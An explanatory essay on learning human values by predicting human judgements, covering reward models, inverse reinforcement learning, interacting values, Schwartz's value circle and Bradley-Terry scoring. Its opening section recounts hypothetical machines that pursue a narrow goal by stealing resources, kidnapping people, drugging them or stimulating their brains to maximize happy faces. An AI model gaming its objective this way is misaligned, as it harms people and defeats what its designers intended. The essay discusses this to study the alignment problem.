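# Predicting human preferences as a way to learn human values, and the problem of interrelated values

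## Learning human values by predicting human judgements

Value learning is the attempt to get an AI system to infer from evidence what people value, instead of having its designers write those values in by hand. A common approach is to train a preference predictor, which is a model that predicts human judgements, such as which of two answers a person will prefer or whether people will call an action wrong. Developers often then train a second system to produce whatever the predictor rates highly, using the predictor in place of the people whose judgements it was trained on.

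A value, as used here, is something a person cares about, such as safety or honesty, that helps explain many of their choices. A preference is a narrower concept, a ranking of one option over another that a person shows in a choice or states in a judgement. Some researchers use the two words interchangeably. Sotala argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that nobody has a satisfactory definition of human values and that the standard concept of preference is not an adequate one.

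### Why not write the values in?

The usual argument against writing values in by hand comes from thinking about a very capable machine with a simple goal. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a machine whose task is to cure cancer. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people to experiment on. Its designers could add prohibitions, but Soares thinks this fails in a predictable way. He takes an early proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who in 2001 suggested training a program to recognize happy faces and voices and then building a machine to bring about as many of them as possible. The cheapest way to do that is to manufacture huge numbers of small animatronic dolls. If the designers insist on real humans, the machine can drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure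 centres of the brain directly. Each patch closes one route while the machine goes on maximizing the same count. (Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.)

As the example illustrates, a system optimizing for a goal that covers only some of the things people care about will often push the rest to extreme values. Soares also claims, without defending it at length, that human values are complex and that getting one dimension badly wrong could destroy most of what is worth having. If he is right, designers would have to specify many dimensions of value precisely and, he notes in parentheses, the relations between them as well.

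His alternative borrows from image recognition. Nobody can write down a formal test for whether a video contains a cat, but programs trained on labelled examples can recognize cats. Perhaps people could teach a machine what is valuable in the same indirect way. Hibbard had come to a similar view by *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Using automatic translation as his model, he suggested that statistical learning might capture human values better than asking people to state them as rules. He also saw that the plan was circular, since learning values accurately requires powerful AI, which can't be made ethical without knowledge of those values.

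### How the predictors work

The best-known kind of predictor is the reward model, which gives each option a single number that developers then use to train another system. Christiano, Leike and colleagues built one for simulated robots and Atari video games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). While an agent practised a task, the program showed a human contractor pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The contractor chose the better clip, called them equal, or declined to compare them. A neural network learned to assign scores that tended to be higher for the preferred clips, and the agent learned by trial and error to earn high scores. These processes ran at the same time, so the agent's new behaviour kept producing new clips to judge. The paper calls the scoring function a "preference-predictor" because the gap between two scores gives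 the probability that a person will pick one clip over the other. The procedure for chatbots is much the same, except that raters compare two written answers to a prompt.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour, assumes that the person is acting more or less effectively to get what they want, and looks for a reward function (a rule that scores situations and actions) that would explain the behaviour. Because people make mistakes, the most common versions assume only that a person picks better options more often than worse ones, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. The program can then use the reward function to predict what the same person would do in other situations. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes learning from comparisons as a search for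 the same hidden reward function using stated preferences. Unlike learning from comparisons, inverse reinforcement learning needs somebody who can perform the task. Christiano and colleagues point out that this is a problem for a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one.

A more direct method is to give a language model a description of a case, and perhaps of a person, and ask it to predict the judgement. For *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) assembled more than 130,000 examples of everyday moral judgement, including whether an act was clearly wrong, whether an excuse was reasonable and which of two situations was more pleasant. They kept to cases on which people largely agreed. After further training on such examples, their best model, now long obsolete, averaged 71% on new cases and 47.9% on a harder set that they had filtered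 to remove superficial cues, where guessing would score about 24%. Researchers have since tried to predict particular individuals as well as majority opinion. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) jointly trained a language model called Chiron to represent psychological traits, predict what individuals do and match the spread of answers in a population. In their own evaluations, it predicted individual behaviour up to 28.4% better, in relative terms, than leading general-purpose models.

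The methods overlap in practice. For the pleasantness task, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a language model on ranked pairs to output one number per situation, which makes it effectively a reward model.

### Predicting a choice and finding the value behind it

Discussions of value learning often conflate the aim of predicting what someone will choose with the aim of learning what they value and why. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) separates the two with an example. Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. A model that predicted he would take that can is correct in either case, but someone shopping for Ben needs to know which he wanted. His choice alone doesn't show this, though other evidence can help, such as the fact that he has always hated anchovies.

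"Preference" can refer to several different things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that the ordering "A over B" could mean that someone is disposed to choose A, likes A more, or has judged A better after consideration, and that none of these includes the reason. Inverse reinforcement learning uses what people do, reward models mostly use what people say when asked to compare two options, and a language model may be predicting answers to a questionnaire. These can disagree. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, connects the problem to a long line of psychological research on the gap between what people say they prefer and what they do, and to an older distinction between the preferences people reveal in their choices and those they would have if they were rational and well informed. A claim that a model accurately predicts "human preferences" is therefore hard to interpret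 without knowing which kind it was predicting.

Learning what people value is a separate task from predicting their judgements. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides this task into identifying which values bear on a decision and estimating how a person ranks them. Ordinary reward learning does neither explicitly, and the paper notes that rewards learned from human feedback generally have no explicit link to specific human values. Someone has to infer the values from the predictor afterwards, and the predictor may not represent them.

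This distinction matters when a system must act for people in situations they have never given an opinion on. It hardly matters for some other purposes, such as recommending music, where a service can guess which songs a listener will enjoy without knowing why.

### The case for prediction

One attraction of predicting human judgements is that it takes little human time. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and a whole task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no ready-made scoring rule. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, developed this approach into a research programme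 based on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn what users intend from enough labelled examples, much as image classifiers learn the fuzzy difference between cats and dogs. The second is that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. If both hold, people could train systems to do things that they cannot do themselves, though Leike and colleagues said that success was not guaranteed.

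Researchers can also test a model's predictions by holding back some of the judgements, training the model on the rest, and counting how often it predicts the unseen ones correctly. It is hard to think of a comparable check on a philosopher's account of what somebody values. How much the test proves depends on where the unseen cases come from. Soares retells an old machine-learning parable in which a program learned to tell photographs of woods with a hidden tank from photographs of empty woods. It did extremely well on held-back photographs from the same batch but failed on new ones. The photographers had taken the pictures with tanks and the pictures without them on different days, one sunny and one cloudy, and the program had learned to detect brightness.

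One preference model from Hendrycks and colleagues ordered 79.5% of ordinary test pairs correctly by pleasantness. But it gave winning $100,000 a score of 15.2, winning $101,000 a score of 14.9 and winning $101,101 only 11.5, and it rated the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than a severe car accident. The model dates from 2020, so it is weak evidence of how often current systems make such mistakes. Still, it shows that a model can order most held-out pairs correctly and get wrong something as basic as more money being better than less.

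The third attraction is that nobody has to settle on a theory of value first. Leike and colleagues claim that their approach is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided there is enough feedback. A utilitarian or a strict believer in moral rules could supply the judgements, and the model would fit them. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) reply in *Full-Stack Alignment* that choosing the questions brings in a theory of value anyway. The number of possible comparisons is infinite, so someone has to select a few. To find out whether a person values integrity, one would ask about truth-telling against kindness, or about keeping a promise under pressure. Knowing that these questions are revealing already takes some idea of what integrity is.

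This reply seems right about finding out what people value, but weaker about prediction. Christiano and colleagues chose their comparisons without a theory of value. They trained several predictors and asked people about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. This was workable, although it made performance worse on some tasks. Such a procedure is designed to find questions that reduce prediction errors, and there is no particular reason those questions should also show how people value integrity.

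### What alignment papers mean by "values"

A review from August 2026 suggests that most papers on aligning AI with human values don't say which of the two aims they are pursuing, or even what they take values to be. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% based values on principles. The reviewers also judged that 90% treated values as measurable.

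The sampling limits how far these figures generalize. Smart and colleagues began with four highly cited papers, among them the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them and concerned "value alignment". They sorted these by citation count and discarded the ones that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Five co-authors annotated these, with two reading each paper. All four starting papers are about training models on human preferences, so it is not very surprising that the papers citing them rely on preferences too. The 82% is best taken as describing one influential research tradition, not everyone who works on values in AI.

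That objection applies less to the 79% figure, since researchers who cite a paper on preference training can still define their terms. The figure's weakness is the annotation, because the annotators agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defined value, with a kappa of 0.22. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect, so 0.22 is low. This may be partly because kappa tends to be low when most answers fall on one side, as they did here, and a version that corrects for this gives 0.50. It seems safe to conclude that a clear majority of these papers leave "values" undefined, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

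A paper can leave "values" undefined without making its predictions any worse. Some researchers in the sample also acknowledge the limits of their work. The reviewers quote one of their starting papers, in which OpenAI researchers wrote that their training procedure matched the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not any broader notion of human values. A problem arises when someone uses the trained predictor to learn about values, because values may not be independent items. Edelman and colleagues attribute to many philosophers the view that values support one another in networks, so that integrity, for instance, requires both honesty and courage.

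A patient might want her doctor to be honest mainly because honesty lets her trust the doctor's advice. A model that has learned only that she prefers honest doctors will predict nearly all of her choices correctly, since honest doctors usually give trustworthy advice. But it hasn't learned her reason, so it could mislead badly when an honest doctor's advice is untrustworthy, or the reverse. Another model might have learned the connection from the same data, and the two could do equally well on the usual test of predicting her choices. If people's values depend on one another in this way or in others, does a model that predicts their judgements well also learn those dependencies?

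## What it means for values to be interrelated

Instrumental dependence is the relation between two values when a person values one thing because they believe it brings about another thing they value. The patient who wants an honest doctor so that she can trust the advice is an example. If she decided that honest doctors gave no better advice than dishonest ones, she would lose this reason to value honesty. De Font-Reaulx argues that such links make people's values predictable in situations nobody has asked them about.

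Two values interact when how much more of one is worth depends on how much of the other is present. In *Is value additive?*, a blog post defending the adding up of values, the philosopher Schwarz mentions that he likes riding his bike and likes listening to music but doesn't like doing both at once. Values that don't interact are additive, meaning their total worth is the sum of separate contributions, each unaffected by the others.

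Values can be correlated across a population, meaning that people who give one value high priority tend to give another either high or low priority. *The heterogeneity of human value types*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that anyone who knows a person is an Orthodox Jew or a devout Muslim can guess a good deal about what that person will eat. A taste for Art Nouveau architecture, by contrast, may reveal little about whether someone likes Nordic folk metal.

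Instrumental dependence, interaction and correlation often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but none of them implies another. A man who walks every morning only because he thinks it lowers his blood pressure values the walks instrumentally. His values for health and walking don't interact, because if his health would be the same whether or not he walked, he wouldn't care about walking, however well or ill he was. The two values need not be correlated across people either. If all his neighbours cared about health and walking exactly as much as he does, there would be no variation to correlate.

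The two values in Schwarz's case interact, but neither depends instrumentally on the other, since he doesn't ride his bike to hear music or play music so that he can ride. We also can't infer from his dislike of the combination whether keen cyclists tend to be keen on music.

Values can be correlated across people without being related in the other two ways. Suppose Ann gives safety 6 points and freedom 2, Omar gives each 4, and Clara gives safety 2 and freedom 6. The more weight a person gives safety, the less they give freedom, so the weights are perfectly negatively correlated. But each person may value having both at exactly 8, the sum of the parts, which makes the values additive within that person, and may care about each for its own sake. Someone who looked only at the correlation might wrongly conclude that safety and freedom interfere with each other.

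### Safety and freedom in an old person's care

An old woman is choosing between care arrangements, and she cares about safety and freedom. Safety means that somebody will find her quickly if she falls, and freedom means that she decides when to get up, when to go out and whom to see. Suppose she values the four possible arrangements as follows.

| | No freedom | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| **No safety** | 0 | 3 |
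| **Safety** | 4 | 10 |

If her values were additive, having both would be worth 4 + 3 = 7, but she puts it at 10. The size of the interaction is the worth of both, minus the worth of each alone, plus the worth of neither: 10 − 4 − 3 + 0 = 3. Safety adds 4 without freedom and 7 with it (from 3 to 10), and freedom adds 3 without safety and 6 with it, so the difference is 3 in both cases. A positive interaction means that each value is worth more when the other is present. Schwarz's bike and music have a negative interaction.

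The table lists outcomes in which her safety and her freedom are both settled, so it leaves out her beliefs about how one affects the other. Those beliefs matter when she has to choose under uncertainty. Suppose a care home offers her freedom, and she has to guess how that will affect her safety. She thinks she has a 20% chance of being safe without freedom, so her prospects without it are worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. She may think freedom would leave that chance unchanged, or she may think walking about would keep her strong and raise it to 60%. In the second case, freedom also has instrumental value for her. The gain she should expect from freedom depends on both this belief and whether her values interact.

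| | Freedom leaves her chance of safety at 20% | Freedom raises it to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **Additive (both worth 7)** | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| **Interacting (both worth 10)** | 3.6 | 6.4 |

The bottom right figure, for instance, is the expected value of a 40% chance of freedom alone (worth 3) and a 60% chance of both (worth 10), which is 7.2, minus the 0.8 she had before. Freedom is worth more than 3 to her if she holds the belief, if her values interact, or both. An observer who learned only that she would give up 4.6 points' worth of comfort for freedom could explain this by the belief without any interaction, or by a larger interaction without the belief. If her physiotherapist told her that walking did nothing for her strength, her wish for freedom would weaken under the first explanation but wouldn't change under the second.

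### Preferential and additive independence

Multi-attribute utility theory is the branch of decision analysis that deals with options that differ in several respects, called attributes. It gives exact conditions for when a person's values combine by addition.

The weaker condition is preferential independence. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if the person's ranking of outcomes that differ only in that group stays the same, whatever the fixed levels of the others. The old woman's values meet this condition because she prefers more safety to less whether or not she has freedom (4 versus 0, and 10 versus 3), and more freedom to less whether or not she is safe. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that if every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest, a sum of separate scores, one for each attribute, can reproduce the person's whole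 ranking. His proof requires preferences without sudden jumps and at least three attributes that matter to the person, or a further condition if there are only two.

Adding separate scores for each value can reproduce a person's ranking of options but still misstate how much she values them. The woman ranks having both first, then safety alone, then freedom alone, then neither. Her own scores for these are 10, 4, 3 and 0, but the additive scores 7, 4, 3 and 0 give the same order. Her ranking is therefore no evidence that the two values interact, although in her own scores they do. Offering her finer grades of safety and freedom would help, because her choices would then show how much of one she would trade for a little more of the other.

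Additive independence is a stricter condition and concerns gambles. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made it central to their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Attributes are additively independent if a person's preferences between gambles depend only on the chances attached to each attribute alone, not on which levels occur together. To test whether this holds for the old woman, we can offer her a choice between two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings both safety and freedom and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings only safety and tails brings only freedom. Both tosses give her a 50% chance of safety and a 50% chance of freedom, so under additive independence she would be indifferent. By the values in her table, however, the first is worth (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 and the second (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5, so she should prefer the first. The difference of 1.5 is half the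 interaction.

Choices between gambles can also depend on attitudes to risk. Someone who hates risk might refuse the toss that could leave her with nothing, even if safety and freedom were worth exactly as much to her together as apart. Keeney and Raiffa therefore distinguish a function that measures worth when outcomes are certain from a utility function that also reflects attitudes to risk. If she prefers one of the two tosses to the other, her utility function is not additive, but this may or may not be because the things she cares about interact.

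### Why philosophers doubt that values add up

The question of whether the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts is much older than decision analysis. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, introduces it with the example of a life, where the simplest view is that a life's value is the sum of the values of its days. Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, warned against assuming this of any whole. He claimed that the value of a whole "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts", and he called such wholes organic.

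Moore's main example is the awareness of something beautiful. He thought this very valuable, and the same object worth little or nothing if nobody is aware of it. The extra worth must come from the combination, because consciousness does not have a large fixed value of its own. If it did, it would add that value to every experience, and Moore thought that many experiences of dull things are worth very little even when there is nothing bad about their objects.

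Moore distinguished the parts of such a whole from means to an end by asking what would be lost if the thing were removed, and this test separates interaction from instrumental dependence. If the thing was only a means, everything good for its own sake could in principle still exist, because only the laws of nature made the means necessary. Removing a part destroys the good thing itself. By this test, safety is a part of what the old woman rates at 10, because no change in the laws of nature could give her the combination of safety and freedom without safety. A panic button is a means, because she would lose nothing if she could be just as safe without one.

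Moore was writing about what is good, but the structure he described also applies to what people care about. His confidence that certain combinations really are better does not carry over. We can agree that somebody might value things in this way without accepting his view of beauty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* puts his view as a formula. If two things have values *a* and *b* on their own, and their combination has a further value *c* "as a whole", then the total is *a* + *b* + *c*. For the old woman this is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. Moore insisted that the parts keep their own values, so safety is still worth 4 when combined with freedom, and the extra 3 belongs to the combination. (Idealist philosophers such as F. H. Bradley had also held that a whole can differ in value from the sum of its parts, but they thought the parts had no separate values within the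 whole, so there was nothing to add up.) One could instead say that the value of a part depends on what it is combined with. Then either safety is worth 7 when combined with freedom, and the total is 7 + 3 = 10, or freedom is worth 6 when combined with safety, and the total is 4 + 6 = 10.

Since these accounts agree on every total, no choice among the four arrangements could show which is right. They can still differ in how well they explain a judgement. Moore thought that when a vicious person is punished, the vice and the pain are both bad, but the two together are better than the vice alone. If the pain stays bad, as Moore thought, the fitting response is satisfaction at justice mixed with sorrow at the suffering. Moore's version seems better here, because if the pain became good by being deserved, the fitting response would be plain joy, which the encyclopedia's entry describes as hard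 to accept.

Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, prefers the other version, in which even intrinsic value (the worth a thing has for its own sake, apart from its effects) varies with context. He argues from a link between values and reasons, since he holds that reasons of all kinds vary with context. On this view, which he calls holism about reasons, a feature that counts in favour of something in one case may count for nothing in another, or count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives an example about belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to think the thing is blue. The usual reason has no force at all here, so it hasn't merely been outweighed. Reasons for action seem to behave similarly.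 If an act is illegal, that usually counts against it, but it may count in favour for a person protesting against an unjust law.

What follows from holism depends on how it is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) defines it as the claim that any consideration that is a reason in one case could behave differently in another. This is only a claim about what is possible, so some considerations might still count the same way in every actual case. It doesn't imply how often considerations interact in ordinary judgements, and a long run of cases without an interaction would not refute it. One could also object that illegality was never what ultimately mattered in the example of the unjust law. Perhaps the protester cares about protecting people and about private life, and illegality is a sign of how an act affects them. The underlying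 reasons could then stay constant even though illegality counts against some acts and in favour of others.

The most practical of these criticisms is about method. Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. James Rachels did this in 1975 to argue that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. In one case a man drowns his young cousin, and in the other he arrives intending to do so but finds the boy already drowning and stands by. Most people find both men equally bad, and Rachels concluded that the distinction doesn't matter morally in euthanasia either. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, called these contrast arguments. According to Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Kagan's objection is that they work only if factors combine by addition. One pair of cases can show how much a factor matters in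 general only if the factor contributes the same amount whatever else is present. Otherwise, the pair shows only how much the factor contributes in those cases.

The old woman's table shows the simplest version of the mistake. If we compare "neither" with "freedom alone", freedom appears to be worth 3. But freedom adds 6 in a safe care home, so using the first figure there would underestimate its value by half. Researchers risk the same mistake when they vary one value in one setting and infer a general weight from the result.

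### Can a finer description remove the interaction?

Schwarz replies that an apparent interaction between values is a sign that the list of values is incomplete. He dislikes music on a bike ride because he can't concentrate on either, and being able to concentrate is a third thing he cares about. Once concentration is on the list, it, the ride and the music can each make a fixed contribution. If he cared only about riding and music, he thinks, he would almost have to want both.

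He handles a view often attributed to Kant in the same way. On that view, happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. This interaction is stronger than the one in the old woman's case, because the ranking of happiness and unhappiness reverses, so preferential independence fails. Brown illustrates the view with values of 6 for a virtuous person who is happy, 4 for a virtuous person who is unhappy, 2 for a vicious person who is unhappy, and 0 for a vicious person who is happy. The interaction between virtue and happiness is 6 − 4 − 0 + 2 = 4. Schwarz suggests that the value at work is people getting what they deserve. If the same four cases are described by virtue and desert instead, their values are additive, with virtue contributing 4 and getting what one deserves contributing 2.

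This result is impressive, but it depends on the numbers. If we distinguish only the four arrangements, we can describe the old woman's options in three ways using two yes-or-no attributes that can vary independently. The attributes can be safety and freedom, or either of these paired with whether the two go together (both present or both absent). The interaction has size 3, 9 or 11, depending on the description, so none of the three removes it.

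Adding a third attribute does work. Perhaps it is "living as she likes without fear", which is worth 3 and is present only when she has both safety and freedom. Then 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. But the new attribute can't vary separately from the other two, so nobody could check its worth by changing it alone. It breaks a rule proposed by the philosopher Graham Oddie, whose proposal Brown discusses. The rule restricts addition to sets of factors in which any feature of one is compatible with any feature of another.

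Brown argues that the value of a whole can always be written as the sum of the values of its parts, if one is free to choose the parts. He points out that the obvious definition, on which the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of Y, counts twice any content the two statements share. If Y is the same statement as X, then "X and X", which is just X, must have twice the value of X, and this is possible only if the value of X is zero. Brown therefore requires that the parts share no content, and he shows that for any values assigned to complete outcomes, there are values for the parts that add up to them.

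Brown's formula yields four parts in the old woman's case. The part "not both safe and free" is worth −13/3, "unsafe or free" is worth 5/3, "safe or not free" is worth 8/3, and "safe or free" is worth 17/3. If she has both safety and freedom, the last three are true, and they sum to 10. If she has safety alone, the first, third and fourth are true, and they sum to 4. The totals for freedom alone (3) and for neither (0) are also correct. But it would be strange to say that she cares about being "unsafe or free", and Brown doesn't claim that parts like these explain why an outcome is good. He concludes that additivity matters little when the parts can't exist on their own, as with statements about a person's life. It matters more for physical things, such as the two halves of a painting, which can hang separately. If the painting is good because of the contrast between its halves, neither half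 has that merit alone.

The replies show that whether attributes interact depends on which ones are listed, and that a failure of addition is a good reason to look for a missing attribute. But the interaction is still a problem for anyone trying to learn what a person values. Brown's method doesn't change the four totals or the figure of 3 calculated from them, so freedom still adds 3 in one setting and 6 in the other. A system that listed only safety and freedom, with fixed weights of 4 and 3, would undervalue the combination. To correct this, it would need either a term for the interaction or the missing attribute.

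Schwarz presents additivity as a constraint on how to think about value, not as a discovery about it. If no list works, he allows that the complete outcome could be the only thing a person ultimately values, in which case additivity holds trivially because there is only one item. He thinks the condition that matters is separability, which means that if swapping some components for others improves one outcome, the same swap improves every outcome. This is essentially Debreu's condition, and it too needs technical assumptions. A commenter on his post pointed out that one of them may fail. If the happiness of deserving people always mattered more than that of undeserving people, there could be a gap between the two ranges of value that no adjustment of happiness would fill. Schwarz agreed that the assumption might fail but wasn't sure this was a serious problem.

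Separability is plausible in some domains. A light bulb's worth to a shopper hardly depends on whether there is milk in the basket, and a charity can often compare two malaria treatments without first deciding how much it cares about literacy. Separability is much less plausible for the parts of a friendship or the terms of a person's care. How closely people's judgements follow addition in a given domain is an empirical question, which psychologists have studied in experiments on moral judgement.

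### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the best-known account of how values are related. Earlier research, such as the Rokeach Value Survey, had identified important values but not much about the relations between them. Schwartz proposed that basic values form a circle. *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) describes the current version, in which neighbouring values have compatible goals and opposite values are in tension. This version has 19 values in four broad regions. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence, which covers concern for other people and the wider world. Hedonism, face (concern for one's public image) and humility lie on the boundaries between regions.

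The original version of Schwartz's theory had ten types of value, among them security, achievement, power and hedonism. *Decision Support System for Technology Opportunity Discovery* (Kitadai, Ito and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its map, which Schwartz derived from 36 samples of people in 20 countries. Respondents rated 56 values by how important each was as a guiding principle in their lives. Each of the 1,540 possible pairs of values has a correlation, which measures how strongly the two ratings go together across respondents. Smallest Space Analysis places every value as a point on a flat surface so that, as far as possible, pairs with higher correlations lie closer together. Schwartz then divided the surface into regions, guided by the types he expected from his theory. The points for achievement, for example, fell between those for power and those for hedonism.

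This method limits what the circle can show in two ways. First, the distances are relative. Values on opposite sides have the lowest correlations in the set, but those correlations needn't be negative, because some people rate nearly everything as important, which raises all the correlations. Second, the correlations come from comparing people with one another, whereas the theory explains them by how acting on one value tends to help or hinder another within the same person. For instance, someone who keeps looking for novelty will find it hard to preserve customs, so people come to favour one or the other. That explanation is reasonable, but upbringing or temperament could produce the same correlations without any conflict in action.

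The old woman's case shows how different the two levels can be. Her safety belongs with security, in the conservation region, and her freedom belongs with self-direction, on the opposite side of the circle in the region of openness to change. People who give security high priority tend to give self-direction relatively less, but for her, each is worth more when she has the other. Someone who used the circle to guess the sign of her interaction would get it wrong, because the circle describes which people care about what, while her table describes what a combination is worth to one of them.

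The theory has good support within its own subject. Yeste and Rosso cite evidence from many cultures for the structure, and studies linking people's values to their behaviour. They also treat the opposition between values as a tendency, since texts often express both sides of a conflict.

### Values of different psychological types

Schwartz's respondents rated all 56 values on the same scale. *The heterogeneity of human value types* criticises much AI alignment research for assuming that values are all the same sort of thing and differ only in weight. Standard utility theory draws no basic distinction between a liking for one flavour of jelly bean and a Muslim's taboo against pork. Nor does it distinguish well between people who are vegan for their health, people who are vegan on principle, and people who are allergic to animal proteins. The essay argues that reflexes, emotions, social norms,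 conscious preferences and sacred values come from different psychological mechanisms, and that a system trying to learn them should account for this.

In the essay's thought experiment, a working mother tells a household AI that she likes chocolate croissants, cobalt blue silk dresses, her baby being safe, promotions at work, criminal justice reform and going to Mass on Sundays. The essay argues that it would help the system to know that these are different types of liking, because people sort things into categories to help them learn and generalize. It then lists six ways in which types of value differ. People will trade some values but not others, and some types reveal more than others about the rest of a person's values. Types also differ in how far people profess them without acting on them, how heritable they are, how they spread through a culture and how much they change over a lifetime.

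Willingness to trade bears most directly on interaction and addition. A utility function can imitate a taboo by giving pork a penalty too large for anything else on offer to offset, and it will then predict every refusal correctly. But the penalty is hard to learn. From seeing a man refuse pork at £10 and at £100, a system could infer only that his price was above £100, and if it treated the taboo as an ordinary dislike, it might predict that he would accept £10,000. Information about the type of value would correct that prediction. Similarly, if a new study found that a vegan diet was bad for the heart, those who were vegan for their health would have a reason to stop, because their preference depends on a belief about the diet's effects, but the ethical vegans would have no such reason.

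The essay offers no experiment to show that a system told about these types would predict people better. Its author concedes that a large enough record of human behaviour would probably, in principle, let a superintelligent AI work out the whole arrangement of human values, including the types, without help from psychologists. The remaining worry is that people would still need a way to check whether the system had got the arrangement right.

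## How comparisons become a score, and what the score cannot show

Reward models usually turn people's choices into scores with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model.

### From choices to scores

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the Bradley-Terry model treats each of a chatbot's answers as having a hidden strength, which raters' choices reflect with some noise. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

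P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 3 gives 95%, and a lead of 6 gives 99.8%.

A neural network takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. For each recorded choice, its loss (the training penalty) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the person chose. Suppose the old woman from the care example chooses safety alone over freedom alone. If an untrained network scores both at 0, it gives her choice a probability of 50%, and the loss is 0.69. The loss would fall to 0.31 if safety scored 1 point higher than freedom, and rise to 3.05 if freedom scored 3 points higher than safety. Training adjusts the network in small steps to lower the average loss over all the recorded choices. Afterwards, the network can score a new answer on its own, without a second answer for comparison.

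*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on score differences. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt changes none of the predictions, so scores for answers to different prompts have no common zero. Researchers can still measure an interaction by comparing score differences across prompts. Suppose they asked the woman about freedom under two prompts, one describing a safe home and the other an unsafe home. From her choices, they could infer that freedom is worth 6 to her in the first and 3 in the second, and the difference of 3 is the interaction. They couldn't tell how much safety is worth to her, because no question compared a safe home with an unsafe one.

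### Two sets of scores for the same woman

The woman gives a score of 0 to having neither safety nor freedom, 4 to safety only, 3 to freedom only and 10 to both. An additive predictor would give the same scores except for both, which it would score 7, the sum of 4 and 3. If her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the two sets of scores predict the following.

| Comparison | Her own scores | Additive scores |
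|---|---|---|
| Safety only over neither | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Freedom only over neither | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Safety only over freedom only | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Both over safety only | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Both over freedom only | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Both over neither | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Both columns favour the same option in every row, so a test that counts correctly predicted choices would give the two predictors the same mark. But they disagree about a gamble. Suppose she can have safety for certain, or toss a coin that brings both safety and freedom on heads and neither on tails. On the additive scores the toss is worth 3.5, less than the 4 for safety. On her own scores it is worth 5, so she should take it. (This assumes that her scores also govern her choices under risk.)

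Keeping the weights at 4 and 3 makes the test of the additive predictor above slightly unfair. An additive model fitted to unlimited data, with all six pairs in equal numbers, would have weights of about 4.7 for safety and 3.7 for freedom. It would still get the gamble wrong, because it would value the toss at 4.2 and safety at 4.7.

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't require scores to be additive. A flexible network can represent the interaction by giving "both" a score of 10 instead of 7, but the data may not lead it to do so. If the woman chose "both" over "safety only" 20 times out of 20, that run would have a 95% chance under her own scores and a 38% chance under the additive scores, so it is only weak evidence for her own. She would have to make the same choice about 60 times in a row before the chance under the additive scores fell to 5%. Asking about the gamble would distinguish the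 two sets of scores with far fewer questions, because she would take the toss 73% of the time under her own scores and 38% under the additive ones.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data can reveal about a reward function, even in unlimited amounts. If people always choose the option they value more, their comparisons reveal little beyond the order. If they make mistakes at the rates given by the Bradley-Terry formula, more often when two options are close in value, the frequency of the mistakes also reveals the sizes of the gaps, so their comparisons can reveal more than those of people who make no mistakes. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact pattern of mistakes. Choices between gambles avoid that dependence because they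 reveal the relative sizes of the gaps even for someone who never makes a mistake.

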